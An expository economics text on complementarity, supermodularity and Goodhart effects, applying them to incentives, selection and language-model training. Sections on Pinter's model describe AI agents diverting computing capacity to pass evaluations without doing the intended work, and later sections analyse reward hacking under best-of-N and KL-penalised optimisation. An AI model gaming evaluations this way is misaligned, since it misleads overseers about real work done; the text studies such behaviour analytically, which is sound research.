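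*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives an extreme version. A homeowner wants a building contractor to finish on time, which is easy to measure, and to be courteous and attentive to detail, which is not. The job is worthless to the homeowner without some effort on the second task. The contractor's cost depends only on total effort, and the contractor is content to do a certain amount of work without a bonus. Under a fixed wage, the contractor does that amount and is willing to divide it as the homeowner wishes. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, moves all the effort to punctuality and makes the job worthless. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. This abrupt shift requires the tasks to be perfect substitutes in the contractor's costs. With weaker substitution, the unmeasured attribute declines gradually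 as the bonus rises, and a small bonus may be worthwhile.

The same paper derives the best reward when the two tasks interact less completely. If there is no error in measuring a, and the optimiser supplies some of both, the best reward per unit of a is

B_a − B_y(C_ay/C_yy),

where B is the benefit to the employer, C is the optimiser's cost net of any private interest, and subscripts denote derivatives. As Holmstrom and Milgrom observe, the cross derivative of the cost appears in the formula and that of the benefit does not. The employer's benefit matters only through its slopes, that is, through how much more of each task is worth at the optimum. Suppose the employer gains 2 from each unit of a and 1 from each unit of y. In the quadratic example the best reward is then 2 + γ, which is 2.5 when γ = 0.5 and 1.5 when γ = −0.5. An employer who mistook the sign would pay too much or too little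 by a full unit.

An employer can sometimes create the missing complementarity. MacDonald and Marx (2001), in *Adverse Specialization*, study activities that are substitutes for the agent and complements for the principal. The best pay scheme makes them complements for the agent too, by reserving large rewards for success on several dimensions at once. This requires some evidence of success on each dimension. When nobody can observe y, the closest equivalent is to reward a score that y helps to produce, such as the number of papers accepted rather than the number submitted.

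*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the multitask argument to AI systems. A designer can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but rewarding it for accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows is difficult. The paper suggests that a weaker reward for speed than the designer could provide may be better overall, and that it may sometimes be best to leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward. That advice suits attributes that are substitutes. If speed and accommodating other drivers were complements, because accommodating them prevented jams that delay the car, a weaker reward for speed would reduce both.

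People's complementarities protect y to the extent that the optimiser's objective includes them. Suppose people value ay, and an optimiser that gives this value a weight of 0.5 maximises θa + 0.5ay − (a² + y²)/2. Raising θ from 1.5 to 2.4 then increases a from 2 to 3.2 and y from 1 to 1.6. But a designer may strengthen the score while reducing the weight on people's values, as happens when λ rises in Wang and Huang's model. If the optimiser maximises 3λa + (1 − λ)ay − (a² + y²)/2, raising λ from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the reward for a by the same amount as before, from 1.5 to 2.4. However, a rises only from 2 to 2.5, and y falls from 1 to 0.5. The two attributes are still complements, but a higher λ directly reduces the optimiser's gain from y, so the objective does not have increasing differences in y and λ.

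## Several attributes and several optimisers

Most of the examples so far have one optimiser, who chooses one measured activity and one unmeasured attribute. In practice, a reward can also affect an attribute indirectly, through other things the optimiser chooses or through the choices of other optimisers. If all the variables are complements, these effects all have the same sign. A single pair of substitutes can give them opposite signs, and then the signs of the interactions may not be enough to determine whether the attribute rises or falls.

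### One push and a whole cluster

Manufacturers that moved away from mass production changed many practices at once. In *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, Milgrom and Roberts describe new firms that make many products, emphasise quality, respond quickly to the market, and use advanced equipment and new forms of organisation. They explain this combination by modelling the practices as complements. Flexible machines switch cheaply between products, which makes small batches and frequent redesigns more worthwhile. Small batches make fast ordering and delivery more valuable. The model predicts that when flexible machines, computer-aided design and communication become cheaper, firms will adopt more of every practice, including those whose costs have not changed.

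A small example shows how a fall in one cost can have this effect. A firm can adopt any of three practices: flexible machines, a wide product range and broad worker training. Each costs 2.5, and each pair adopted together adds 2 to revenue. One practice alone loses 2.5, two lose 3 and all three lose 1.5, so the firm adopts none. If the cost of the machines falls to 0.5, the machines alone still lose 0.5, and the machines with one other practice lose 1. But all three together now gain 0.5, so the firm goes from adopting none to adopting all three, although only one cost fell.

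Supermodularity implies that the gain from raising several variables together is at least the sum of the gains from raising each alone. Here the separate gains after the fall in cost are −0.5, −2.5 and −2.5, while the joint gain is 0.5. A firm that tried the practices one or two at a time would reject all of them. Milgrom and Roberts point out in their essay on Japan that a piecemeal reform may lower performance until the last piece is in place, so managers may abandon it too early. The same arithmetic applies to practices that people dislike. If three ways of inflating a score complement one another, a fall in the cost of one can lead people to adopt all three.

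The new manufacturing practices arrived together, which fits this account but does not prove it. Cheaper computing may have lowered the cost of each practice separately, in which case they would have spread together even without complementarity.

### Short-run and long-run responses

The parts of a cluster rarely change at the same speed. The Le Chatelier principle compares the first response to a change with the final one. Paul Samuelson brought it into economics as the claim that, near a long-run equilibrium, a consumer's compensated demand for a good responds more to its own price in the long run than in the short run. Milgrom and Roberts (1996), in *The LeChatelier Principle*, extended it to large price changes, uncompensated demand and many other maximisation problems, including some non-concave ones. Dekel and colleagues later extended it to adjustment costs.

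For complements, the principle follows from Topkis's theorem. Suppose measured effort a can adjust at once and the unmeasured attribute y only later. When θ rises, a first rises to its best level given the old y. In the long run y ends at least as high as it began, and a higher y makes a further increase in a worthwhile. In the quadratic example with γ = 0.5, raising θ from 1 to 2 first moves a from 2 to 3 while y stays at 2. Once y can adjust, a reaches 3.33 and y reaches 2.67. An evaluator who measured y soon after the reform would find no change and miss the later improvement.

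The proof also covers two substitutes, since reversing the sign of one turns them into complements. It can fail if the two are complements at some levels and substitutes at others. A workshop earns 10 if it has either two workers, or one worker and a machine that costs 3. At a wage of 2, it employs two workers and no machine, for a profit of 6. If the wage rises to 6, its best long-run plan is to replace one worker with the machine and earn 1. Until the machine arrives, employing two workers would lose 2, so the workshop dismisses both. Employment falls by two in the short run and by only one in the long run. The machine complements the first worker, who can produce nothing alone, but substitutes for the second.

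### How one pair of substitutes breaks the prediction

Consider a researcher who chooses the depth y and the breadth z of a project after settling on a writing effort a. The terms in y and z are

y + z + 0.2ay + 0.6az − 0.5yz − (y² + z²)/2.

Writing complements both depth and breadth, but depth and breadth are substitutes. If higher pay for papers raises a from 1 to 2, breadth rises from 1.33 to 2 and depth falls from 0.53 to 0.4. Depth would have risen by 0.2 if breadth had stayed fixed, but the extra writing favours breadth more strongly, and the extra breadth makes depth less worthwhile. We therefore can't predict that depth will rise with writing just because the two are complements.

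Reversing a variable's sign, as before, can fix some patterns of this kind. If breadth were a substitute for both writing and depth, we could measure narrowness, −z, instead. Writing, depth and narrowness would then all be complements, and a reward for writing would raise all three.

We can see which patterns this method can repair by drawing θ and each choice as points in a diagram. A positive link joins two points that are complements in the objective, and a negative link joins two that are substitutes. Reversing a variable changes the sign of every link attached to it. Any loop through that variable contains exactly two of those links, so its number of negative links stays the same or changes by two. A triangle with one or three negative links therefore keeps at least one, whichever variables we reverse. The researcher's choices of writing, depth and breadth form such a triangle.

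If every loop has an even number of negative links, some set of reversals makes all the links positive. Topkis's theorem then applies as long as the feasible set is a sublattice after the reversals, as it is when each variable has its own upper and lower limit. Each variable moves in the direction given by the product of the signs along any path from θ to it. If a loop has an odd number of negative links, two paths from θ to the same variable can have opposite signs, and the outcome then depends on the sizes of the effects. Sarver's example, in which the parameter favoured two activities that were substitutes, contains such a loop, formed by the parameter and the two activities.

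Constraints can cause the same problem. Reversing y by setting x = −y turns the budget a + y ≤ 2 into a − x ≤ 2, which defines a sublattice. With three attributes on one budget, at least two must have the same sign whichever ones are reversed, so no reversal makes the budget set a sublattice.

Some substitutes are harmless. Milgrom and Roberts consider core variables that complement one another and local variables that each interact with only one core variable. The local variables may be substitutes for that core variable, or for each other within the same part of the firm. We can first choose the best local variables for each level of their core variable. This adds a term that depends on that core variable alone, so the objective remains supermodular in the core variables. For example, suppose that significance complements writing effort, and that time spent on public lectures is a substitute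 for significance and does not interact with writing effort. A reward for writing may reduce the lectures, but it cannot reduce significance.

### A shortcut to the score

A shortcut that the reward also pays for is not local in this sense, because it interacts with θ as well as with the attribute it damages. As an illustration, suppose a university counts papers, and a researcher can produce them through ordinary effort a or by slicing one study into several papers, g. Let y be the significance of the work. The researcher maximises

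θ(a + g) + y + 0.4ay − 0.6gy − (a² + g² + y²)/2,

where no variable can be negative. Effort and significance are complements. Slicing and significance are substitutes, since an important study loses more when its author divides it.

| θ | Effort a | Slicing g | Score a + g | Significance y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 0 | 1.07 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
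| 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 2.5 | 5.83 | 0.83 |

The first unit of slicing gains the researcher θ in reward and loses 0.6y. Up to θ = 1, the loss is at least as large as the gain, so the researcher does not slice. A larger reward then changes only effort, which raises significance. Above θ = 1, the researcher slices, and the reward's effect through slicing is stronger than its effect through effort, so significance falls by about 0.42 for each unit increase in θ. Once θ passes about 2.14, significance is lower than with no reward.

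A trial at low θ can mislead here too, even though no interaction changes sign. Raising θ from 0.5 to 1 improves significance, but raising it further to 3 reduces significance. Some experiments have found a similar rise and fall in quality. The fall is hard to predict from data collected before the turning point, because g is zero throughout that range and the researcher's choices provide no information about how slicing affects significance.

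The score rises by about 1.19 per unit of θ before slicing begins and by about 2.08 afterwards. An evaluator who sees only the score might take the faster rise as a sign of success. If the university could prevent slicing at θ = 2, the score would fall from 3.75 to 2.86, but significance would rise from 1.25 to 2.14.

The Le Chatelier principle fails for effort here. If θ rises from 1 to 2 and significance cannot change at first, effort rises from 1.67 to 2.67. When significance later drops, effort falls to 2.5 and slicing rises from 1 to 1.25.

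### When optimisers respond to one another

With several optimisers, the best choice for each may depend on what the others choose. In a *supermodular game*, each player's payoff is supermodular in that player's own choices and has increasing differences between those choices and everyone else's, so more activity by one player never lowers another's gain from increasing activity. Topkis introduced these games in 1979, and Vives developed their use in economics. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) gives examples including search for trading partners, technology adoption, and price competition.

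An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which each player's choice is best given the others'. A supermodular game has a highest and a lowest equilibrium if the range of choices is bounded and mild continuity conditions hold. The highest can be found by starting every player at the top of the permitted range and repeatedly switching each to their highest best response. No choice can rise in the first round, because every player starts at the top. Lower choices by the other players cannot raise a player's highest best response, so the choices keep falling until they settle at the highest equilibrium. Starting from the bottom and using the lowest best responses leads up to the lowest equilibrium.

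If a common parameter θ has increasing differences with each player's own choices, the highest and lowest equilibria both rise with it. A higher θ raises each best response, so the choices at every step of the procedure are at least as high as they would be under a lower θ. This result covers an unmeasured attribute only if the attribute meets the conditions as one of the players' choices. Each researcher's significance must therefore complement both that researcher's own paper count and whatever the colleagues choose, and complementarity among the researchers' paper counts is not enough.

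*Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (Ezra, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to a team that earns a reward if a project succeeds. Each member chooses which costly actions to take and receives a set payment if the project succeeds. If the actions are complements in the probability of success, raising some payments without lowering any may add actions to the highest equilibrium but never removes any.

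For example, suppose two members can each take one action at a cost of 0.1. The project succeeds with probability 0.6 if both act, 0.1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. The second member is paid 0.3 if the project succeeds. If the first member is paid 0.1 for success, acting raises their expected payment by at most 0.05, which is less than the cost, so they never act. The second member does not act either, because acting alone is not worth the cost. If the first member's payment rises to 0.3, acting raises each member's expected payment by 0.15 when the other acts, so both acting becomes an equilibrium. The second member may then start to act, although their own payment has not changed. But neither acting is still an equilibrium, so the higher payment does not guarantee any improvement.

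The result does not cover cases where the employer raises one payment and lowers another. Ezra and colleagues show that, with only two members, the highest equilibrium can change at most once for each available action when one payment rises and the other stays fixed. If the other payment falls instead, the number of changes can grow exponentially with the square root of the number of actions.

### Trials, multipliers and harmful acts

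When players respond to one another, rewarding everyone affects each person's behaviour differently from rewarding that person alone. Vives shows that if each player's best choice rises with the average choice at a rate r, between zero and one, the equilibrium response to a parameter is 1/(1 − r) times the direct response. Suppose each researcher's best amount of slicing is 0.2θ plus half the average amount among colleagues. Raising θ from 1 to 2 for a single researcher in a large profession increases that person's slicing by 0.2. Raising it for everyone increases each person's slicing by 0.4, from 0.4 to 0.8, so a trial on a few researchers would find only half the effect. If the best amount instead fell with colleagues' average at the same rate, raising θ for everyone would increase each person's slicing by about 0.13, and the trial would overstate the effect.

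When r exceeds one at some equilibrium, there can be several equilibria, which also complicates tests for complementarity. With three equilibria, the highest and lowest rise with θ, but the middle one can fall. Vives and Vravosinos report that an equilibrium that moves continuously in the wrong direction is unstable, so players who keep adjusting to each other tend to move away from it. Milgrom and Roberts prove that under a wide range of learning rules, players' choices eventually lie between the lowest and highest equilibria, but the rules do not determine which equilibrium they reach.

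The definition does not require players to benefit from one another's activity. In an arms race, a country gains more from additional weapons when its rival has more. In some models of bank runs, withdrawing money becomes more worthwhile as other depositors withdraw theirs. Milgrom and Roberts show that every player likes the highest equilibrium best if each player's payoff rises with the others' choices, and the lowest best if it falls. In the second case, raising a parameter that encourages a harmful act makes the best available equilibrium worse.

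Whether a game is supermodular can depend on how the observer describes the choices. Milgrom and Roberts find that their multi-period arms race is supermodular if each country's choice is described as its stock of weapons in each period, but not if it is described as its new investment in each period. Reversing the order of one player's choices turns a two-player game of substitutes into one of complements. This method fails for three firms that each prefer to produce less when the others produce more, because at least one pair remains substitutes whichever firms' orders are reversed.

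Alexandrov and Bedre-Defolie (2017) show in *LeChatelier-Samuelson principle in games and pass-through of shocks* that the Le Chatelier principle carries over to supermodular games. A player's long-run response, after the other players have adjusted too, is at least as large as the short-run response. When some choices are substitutes, the result requires further conditions.

### Diversion in a market of AI agents

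Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which harmful acts can reinforce one another. Many small firms each give an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity A. The agent diverts an amount b to an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without doing the intended work, and uses the rest for production. It maximises

m(X)Π(A − b) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀).

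The first term is the firm's expected profit, and the second is the proxy score from the diverted capacity. The weight ψ plays the role of θ, and b₀ determines how quickly the marginal reward from diversion declines. Total diversion across all firms, X, raises the probability of a common loss that destroys part of the economy's output, so the expected share of profits that the firm keeps, m(X), falls as X rises.

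Common risk makes diversion a supermodular game. When other agents divert more, the firm expects to keep less of its profit, so its agent gives up less by diverting too. This assumes that the loss reduces profits more than it reduces the proxy score. If it reduced both in the same proportion, this feedback would disappear.

Wages work in the opposite direction. When agents leave less capacity for production, firms want fewer workers, and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful capacity more profitable at the margin, so diversion by some agents discourages diversion by others. Pinter calls this price discipline. If the probability of the loss is fixed, price discipline is the only interaction left, and the equilibrium is unique.

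The parameters determine which effect is larger. In Pinter's main illustration, the common loss destroys 99% of output, and the model's equations imply that the risk effect is larger until agents divert about 94% of all capacity. Below that level, each agent's best response rises with the others' diversion, as in a supermodular game. Three equilibria lie in this range, with agents diverting about 3%, 35% and 87% of capacity. The probability of the common loss is about 14% in the lowest of these and 99% in the highest. Agents have the same objectives in all three, and only their expectations about one another differ.

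As the theory predicts, raising ψ increases diversion in the lowest and highest equilibria and reduces it in the middle one. The illustration uses a ψ of 0.023. The two lower equilibria no longer exist above about 0.027, so a small increase in the weight on the score can move the economy from low diversion to high. Lowering ψ slightly afterwards might not reverse the change, because the high-diversion equilibrium exists until ψ falls to about 0.017. The model does not specify how the economy moves between equilibria.

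These parameters are illustrative. To get more plausible ones, Pinter asked four language models to assess a hypothetical population of 10,000 software firms. Their central answers imply a single equilibrium with relatively low diversion, and common risk adds little to that diversion. The twelve assessments are weak evidence about real firms, but they do not support treating the three-equilibrium case as typical.

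A version with two industries departs further from a supermodular game. If device producers install more AI capacity, they make more devices, and software becomes relatively scarce. Its price rises, so the agents in software firms divert less, even if the agents in device firms divert more. If all the interactions were complementary, an expansion that raised diversion in one industry could not reduce it in the other. Diversion falls in software firms only if the two goods are not too easy to substitute for each other. With labour's share of revenue at 0.4, the elasticity of substitution must be below 3.5. In one numerical example, a small expansion in one industry reduces total diversion by 0.021 per unit of added capacity, while an expansion in the other raises it by 0.634.

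Firms' attempts to control their agents interact through wages too. If owners in every firm pay for hidden tests, which lower ψ, production expands and wages rise. Higher wages make useful work less profitable, which partly offsets the reduction in diversion. A firm that estimated the benefit of testing from its own trial, at a fixed wage, would overestimate this part of the effect. It would also leave out the fall in common risk, which encourages agents in every firm to do more useful work.

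Pinter also considers a single controller that directs the agents of many firms. Unlike a small agent, this controller takes into account that diversion lowers the wages its firms pay, which makes diversion more attractive, and raises the risk to all its firms' profits, which makes diversion less attractive. Merging many optimisers into one can therefore increase or reduce diversion.

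## Scores that are noisy signals

In the earlier sections the optimiser produced the unmeasured attribute, for example by deciding how deeply to work. An optimiser can also select among finished candidates, as an editor does with manuscripts, or as a program does when it samples 100 answers from a language model and keeps the highest-rated one. Selecting doesn't change the candidates, so costs and budgets no longer matter. The outcome depends on how the attribute varies with the score among the candidates.

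Suppose the score is s = y + e, where y is the unmeasured attribute and e is an error. Here, pushing harder means setting a stricter cutoff or picking the top scorer from a larger pool. Whether a higher score is better news about y depends on the distribution of e, even though the score includes y.

### When a higher score is good news

Let p(y, s) be the joint probability density of the attribute and the score among the candidates. It is *log-supermodular* if, for any y′ > y and s′ > s,

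p(y′, s′) p(y, s) ≥ p(y′, s) p(y, s′).

This is the supermodular inequality with products in place of sums, so it means log p is supermodular. It requires high attributes to go with high scores throughout the range, which is stronger than a positive correlation.

Let f(s | y) be the density of scores among candidates with attribute y. It equals p(y, s) divided by a term that depends only on y, and that term cancels from the inequality. The condition therefore means that the ratio f(s | y′)/f(s | y) never falls as s rises. Statisticians call this the *monotone likelihood ratio property*.

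Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls one score "more favorable" than another if it leads to a better belief about y whatever the observer believed beforehand, unless the observer was already certain of y. One belief is better than another if, for every threshold, y is at least as likely to exceed it, and for some threshold, more likely. Milgrom proves that every higher score is more favorable than every lower one if and only if the likelihood ratio strictly rises with the score.

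By Bayes' rule, the odds of y′ against y after a score of s are the prior odds multiplied by f(s | y′)/f(s | y). If this ratio ever falls as s rises, an observer who considers only those two values possible will treat the higher score as bad news. If the ratio always rises, each value above any given threshold gains probability relative to each value below it, so the total probability above the threshold rises. Milgrom extends the result to ranges of scores, showing that raising the minimum accepted score selects a better group.

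If the score s is y plus an independent error with density g, then f(s | y) = g(s − y). The cross derivative of log g(s − y) in s and y is −(log g)″, which is non-negative if log g is concave. An error whose log density is concave is called *log-concave*, and it gives the score the monotone likelihood ratio property. For a standard normal error, log g(s − y) is −(s − y)²/2 plus a constant, so its cross derivative is 1.

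The same condition covers other ways of selecting more strongly on the score, such as picking the highest scorer of n candidates. If F(s) is the share of candidates who score below s, this multiplies the density p(y, s) by nF(s)ⁿ⁻¹. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, show that this factor favours high scores more strongly as n rises, in the likelihood-ratio sense. If p is log-supermodular, the winner's density is then log-supermodular in y, s and n together. Quah and Strulovici derive the known result that integrating out some of the variables keeps such a density log-supermodular. Integrating out s shows that a larger pool never worsens the distribution of the winner's y.

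Training a language model can work in a similar way. A common method maximises the average score minus β times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the trained model's outputs depart from the original model's. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each output by a factor proportional to exp(s/β). The weight on the score is therefore θ = 1/β, and the log of the factor contains the term θs, whose cross derivative in θ and s is 1. If p is log-supermodular and a best policy exists, raising θ never worsens the distribution of y. Log-supermodularity thus guarantees a monotone response under selection, as Topkis's conditions do in production.

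### Normal and Cauchy errors

Suppose y is 0 or 1 with equal odds. With standard normal error, the likelihood ratio is exp(s − ½), which rises forever. With Cauchy error, whose density is proportional to 1/(1 + e²), the ratio is

(1 + s²)/(1 + (s − 1)²).

It rises until s is about 1.62 and then sinks back towards 1. The table gives the probability that y = 1.

| Score s | Normal error, score exactly s | Cauchy error, score exactly s | Cauchy error, score s or higher |
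|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.62 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

A score of 10 requires an error of 10 if y = 0 and of 9 if y = 1. Under the normal distribution, the smaller error is more than 13,000 times as likely. Under the Cauchy distribution, it is only 1.23 times as likely, so the score is weak evidence about y. With Cauchy errors, a cutoff of 1 maximizes the average quality of the accepted group, and a stricter cutoff lowers it. If we pick the highest scorer of n candidates, the chance that the winner has y = 1 also rises and then falls, from 50% for n = 1 to 57% for 2, 63% for 5, 61% for 10 and 52% for 100.

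Cauchy error can arise from ordinary normal errors when nobody knows how reliable each scorer is. The ratio of two independent standard normal variables is Cauchy, so a suitable mixture of precise and erratic scorers produces exactly this distribution. A higher score would always be good news if the editor knew each scorer's spread σ, but when σ is unknown, a very high score is mainly evidence of an erratic scorer. Averaging over σ destroys log-supermodularity because the signs of the interactions conflict. When s is above y, log f has a positive interaction between s and y and between s and σ, but a negative one between y and σ. Reversing any one variable flips two of these signs, so no reversal can make all three positive.

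Lagziel and Lehrer (2019), in *A Bias of Screening*, show that stricter screening can lower the average value of accepted items even when the assessments are unbiased. Heinsalu (2019), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening*, considers an independent error for which g′/g strictly increases at all values above some e*. If y has an upper limit, then among scores more than e* above that limit, every higher score is worse news about y. For Cauchy error e* is 1, so the result guarantees that the probability that y = 1 falls as s rises above 2, although in the example it starts falling earlier. Exponential tails are the borderline case, in which g′/g is constant. If the error has density ½e^(−|e|), the probability that y = 1 is 0.73 at every score above 1.

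Heinsalu also cites tax data in which the tenth of people declaring the least wealth had more total wealth than the next tenth. Declared wealth is a score for true wealth, and here a lower score indicated more wealth. But people who hide wealth choose how much to underreport, so these data do not isolate the effect of independent error.

### Heavy-tailed error

An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens to y as the cutoff rises without limit. Their Theorem 5 assumes that:

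- y and e are independent, and y has a finite mean;
- e is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed, which means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a high value about twice as often as a single error does;
- y has a sufficiently lighter tail than e, so that tᵖP(y > t)/P(e > t) tends to zero for some p > 1.

The average of y among candidates with s ≥ t then tends to the average of y among all candidates, so in the limit selection does not improve the average. The Cauchy example meets these assumptions, so its probability returns to 0.5.

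Theorem 6, by contrast, gives conditions under which the average of y among the selected candidates grows without limit. It again assumes that y and e are independent and that y has a finite mean, but now y has no upper bound and P(e > t + 1)/P(e > t) tends to zero. The condition on e holds for normal error but not for exponential error.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a less technical account of these two theorems, explains the difference by how very high scores usually arise. If y and e are both standard normal, a very high score is much more likely to come from moderately large values of both than from an extreme value of one, and a candidate with score s has an expected y of s/2. With heavy tails, a very high score is more likely to come from one extreme value, which is almost always the error if the error has the heavier tail.

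These theorems describe a limit, but log-concavity of the error determines whether quality can fall before that limit is reached. The tail of a log-concave density falls at least exponentially, so heavy-tailed error is never log-concave. Light-tailed error can also violate log-concavity. For example, suppose nine candidates in ten have an error very close to 0, and the tenth has found a trick that adds about 3 points. If y is 0 or 1, a score near 1 indicates y = 1, a score near 3 indicates y = 0, and a score near 4 indicates y = 1 again.

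### Penalties and dependent errors

Kwa and colleagues obtain a related result for training with a KL penalty. If the score is heavy-tailed under the original model, then for any target score and any positive limit on KL divergence from that model, some policy has an average score above the target and stays within the limit. One such policy gives all outputs that score above t a combined probability of c/t. This adds at least about c to the average score, while the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. If y is light-tailed, its average approaches a value no higher than the original model's. The penalty therefore cannot rule out such policies, although the theorem does not show that training would find them.

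Kwa and colleagues conclude that if y and e are independent and light-tailed, and y has no upper bound, the average of y under the best policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. Because exp(θ(y + e)) is the product of exp(θy) and exp(θe), independence lets the reward act on y and e separately. The argument requires a best policy to exist at each β, but for some light-tailed distributions, such as the exponential, none exists when β is small.

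To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open *reward models*, trained to predict how people would rate a language model's answers. On 16,000 sequences that a chat model generated, the larger reward model's scores looked approximately normal. On random text, the smaller model's scores also looked approximately normal, but the larger model's results were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores, but the best of these were too improbable to exploit without a large KL divergence. Producing such a sequence 1% of the time would require 13.35 units of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The tests cover two fairly small models and only a tiny part of the possible text. Also, a light-tailed score suggests but doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed.

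Light tails also protect y less when the error depends on y. If the error is independent of y, selecting candidates above a cutoff never gives a lower average y than picking at random, because a candidate with a higher y is at least as likely to pass. If the error depends on y, selection can do worse than random even when the errors average zero at every value of y. Suppose a reviewer gives every sound paper (y = 1) a score of 1 and every worthless paper (y = 0) a score of 2 or −2 with equal probability. Any cutoff between 1 and 2 then accepts only worthless papers.

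Kwa and colleagues give a milder example. Let y be standard normal, and let the error be zero except when y is between −1 and 1, where it is normal with variance 4. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from candidates in that range. The paper gives the limiting average of y as 0, but it should be 1, because within the range a higher y still makes an extreme score much more likely. With either value, the average stops growing even though the error is unbiased and light-tailed.

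Work on Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, has developed similarly. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. They prove that which case applies depends on the tail of the error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. In one of its examples, large errors tend to occur where the goal is small, so optimising the measure drives the goal towards zero, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail.

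In experiments with language models, quality does rise and then fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) measures accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when a reward model picks the best of N answers. Accuracy first improves with N and then declines. Subtracting an estimate of uncertainty from each score, which penalises unusual answers, makes accuracy improve consistently with N. Heavy tails, a dependent error or a trick worth a few points could each produce a rise and fall, so the pattern alone is not enough to identify the cause. Kwa and colleagues found light tails, so they think dependence explains the declines in earlier experiments. Khalaf and colleagues instead look for the N at which true quality peaks, but their procedure needs a sample of answers whose true quality is known.

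### Decisions under uncertainty

An editor who sees only a score must average over the possible values of y before deciding whether to accept a paper. Many optimisers also choose before they know demand, the weather or a rival's plans. Averaging preserves supermodularity and increasing differences. If an inequality between sums of payoffs holds in every state of the world, it still holds when we weight each state's payoffs by its probability and add them up.

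Single crossing may fail when payoffs are averaged over states. In an example from Quah and Strulovici, an upward move in a bad state loses 1 at a low parameter value and 2 at a high one. In a good state, it gains 2 at the low value and 1 at the high one. Each state satisfies single crossing, since raising the parameter never turns a gain into a loss. But if the states are equally likely, raising the parameter changes the average from a gain of ½ to a loss of ½.

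Their condition for preserving single crossing is that wherever the move loses in one state and gains in another, the ratio of the loss to the gain must not rise with the parameter. The example violates this condition because the ratio rises from ½ to 2. For two states, the condition is necessary and sufficient for single crossing to hold under all positive weights. For more states, it is sufficient that every pair of states satisfies it.

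Quah and Strulovici apply this to a monopolist that sets output before it knows demand. When marginal cost falls, the firm produces more if it becomes less averse to a given risk as its profit grows and if demand at any given output is at least as elastic in states with a higher price. The result doesn't require profit to be concave in output.

Athey (2002), in *Monotone Comparative Statics Under Uncertainty*, studies which combinations of payoffs and probabilities make such predictions valid. In the case closest to selection, the optimiser observes a signal and then acts. If the payoff satisfies single crossing in the action and the unknown state, and the joint density of the state and signal is log-supermodular, a higher signal leads to a higher action.

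Suppose the editor gains 1 by accepting a paper with y = 1 and loses 2 by accepting one with y = 0, so accepting is worthwhile when the probability of y = 1 exceeds ⅔. If the error is normal, the editor should accept every paper that scores above about 1.19, but if it is Cauchy, the editor should accept only papers that score between 1 and 3, and reject the highest scorers along with the lowest. In Quah and Strulovici's terms, the ratio of expected loss to expected gain is 2f(s | 0)/f(s | 1), and the monotone likelihood ratio property keeps this ratio from rising with s.

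Athey's (1998) working paper, *Comparative Statics Under Uncertainty*, emphasises that stronger assumptions about payoffs allow weaker ones about probabilities. If the gain from a higher action never falls as y rises, a higher score need only improve the belief about y, in Milgrom's sense, for the editor's own prior. The likelihood ratio need not rise everywhere. If the gain merely changes sign once, this may not be enough, because the improved belief could shift probability from values of y with a large gain to higher values with a small one.

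Two unmeasured attributes create a further difficulty. Suppose the score reveals whether the first attribute is low or high, while the second is equally likely to be low or high whatever the score. Suppose also that accepting a paper gives the four payoffs above, with the first attribute as the parameter and the second as the state. Single crossing holds in the two attributes together, and their joint density with the score is log-supermodular. Yet the editor should accept papers with the low score and reject those with the high one. Quah and Strulovici's results rule this out if the payoff from acceptance never falls when either attribute rises.

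## Checking complementarity when everything is measured

The predictions about unmeasured attributes depend on the signs of interactions, which were assumed in the earlier examples. To learn a sign from data, an investigator must record both attributes, at least for a while or in a few places. Economists then use two main methods. In a *performance test*, they check whether two practices together achieve more than the sum of what each achieves alone. In an *adoption test*, they check whether firms or people who choose more of one practice also choose more of the other.

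### The performance test

Suppose a company randomly assigns flexible machines and broad worker training to its factories, then records average yearly profit per worker in thousands of dollars.

| | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Old machines | 10 | 11 |
| Flexible machines | 11.5 | 13.5 |

The average with both practices is f(1,1), the average with neither is f(0,0), and the averages with only one are f(1,0) and f(0,1). The practices are complements if f(1,1) + f(0,0) is at least f(1,0) + f(0,1). Here the sums are 23.5 and 22.5, so the interaction is 1. Flexible machines add 1.5 without training and 2.5 with it.

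The recorded outcome must be the optimiser's own objective. For a firm, profit after all costs would work but output alone would not, because two practices can be complements in production and substitutes in costs. The outcome must also be in units that can be added, since taking its logarithm can change the sign of the interaction.

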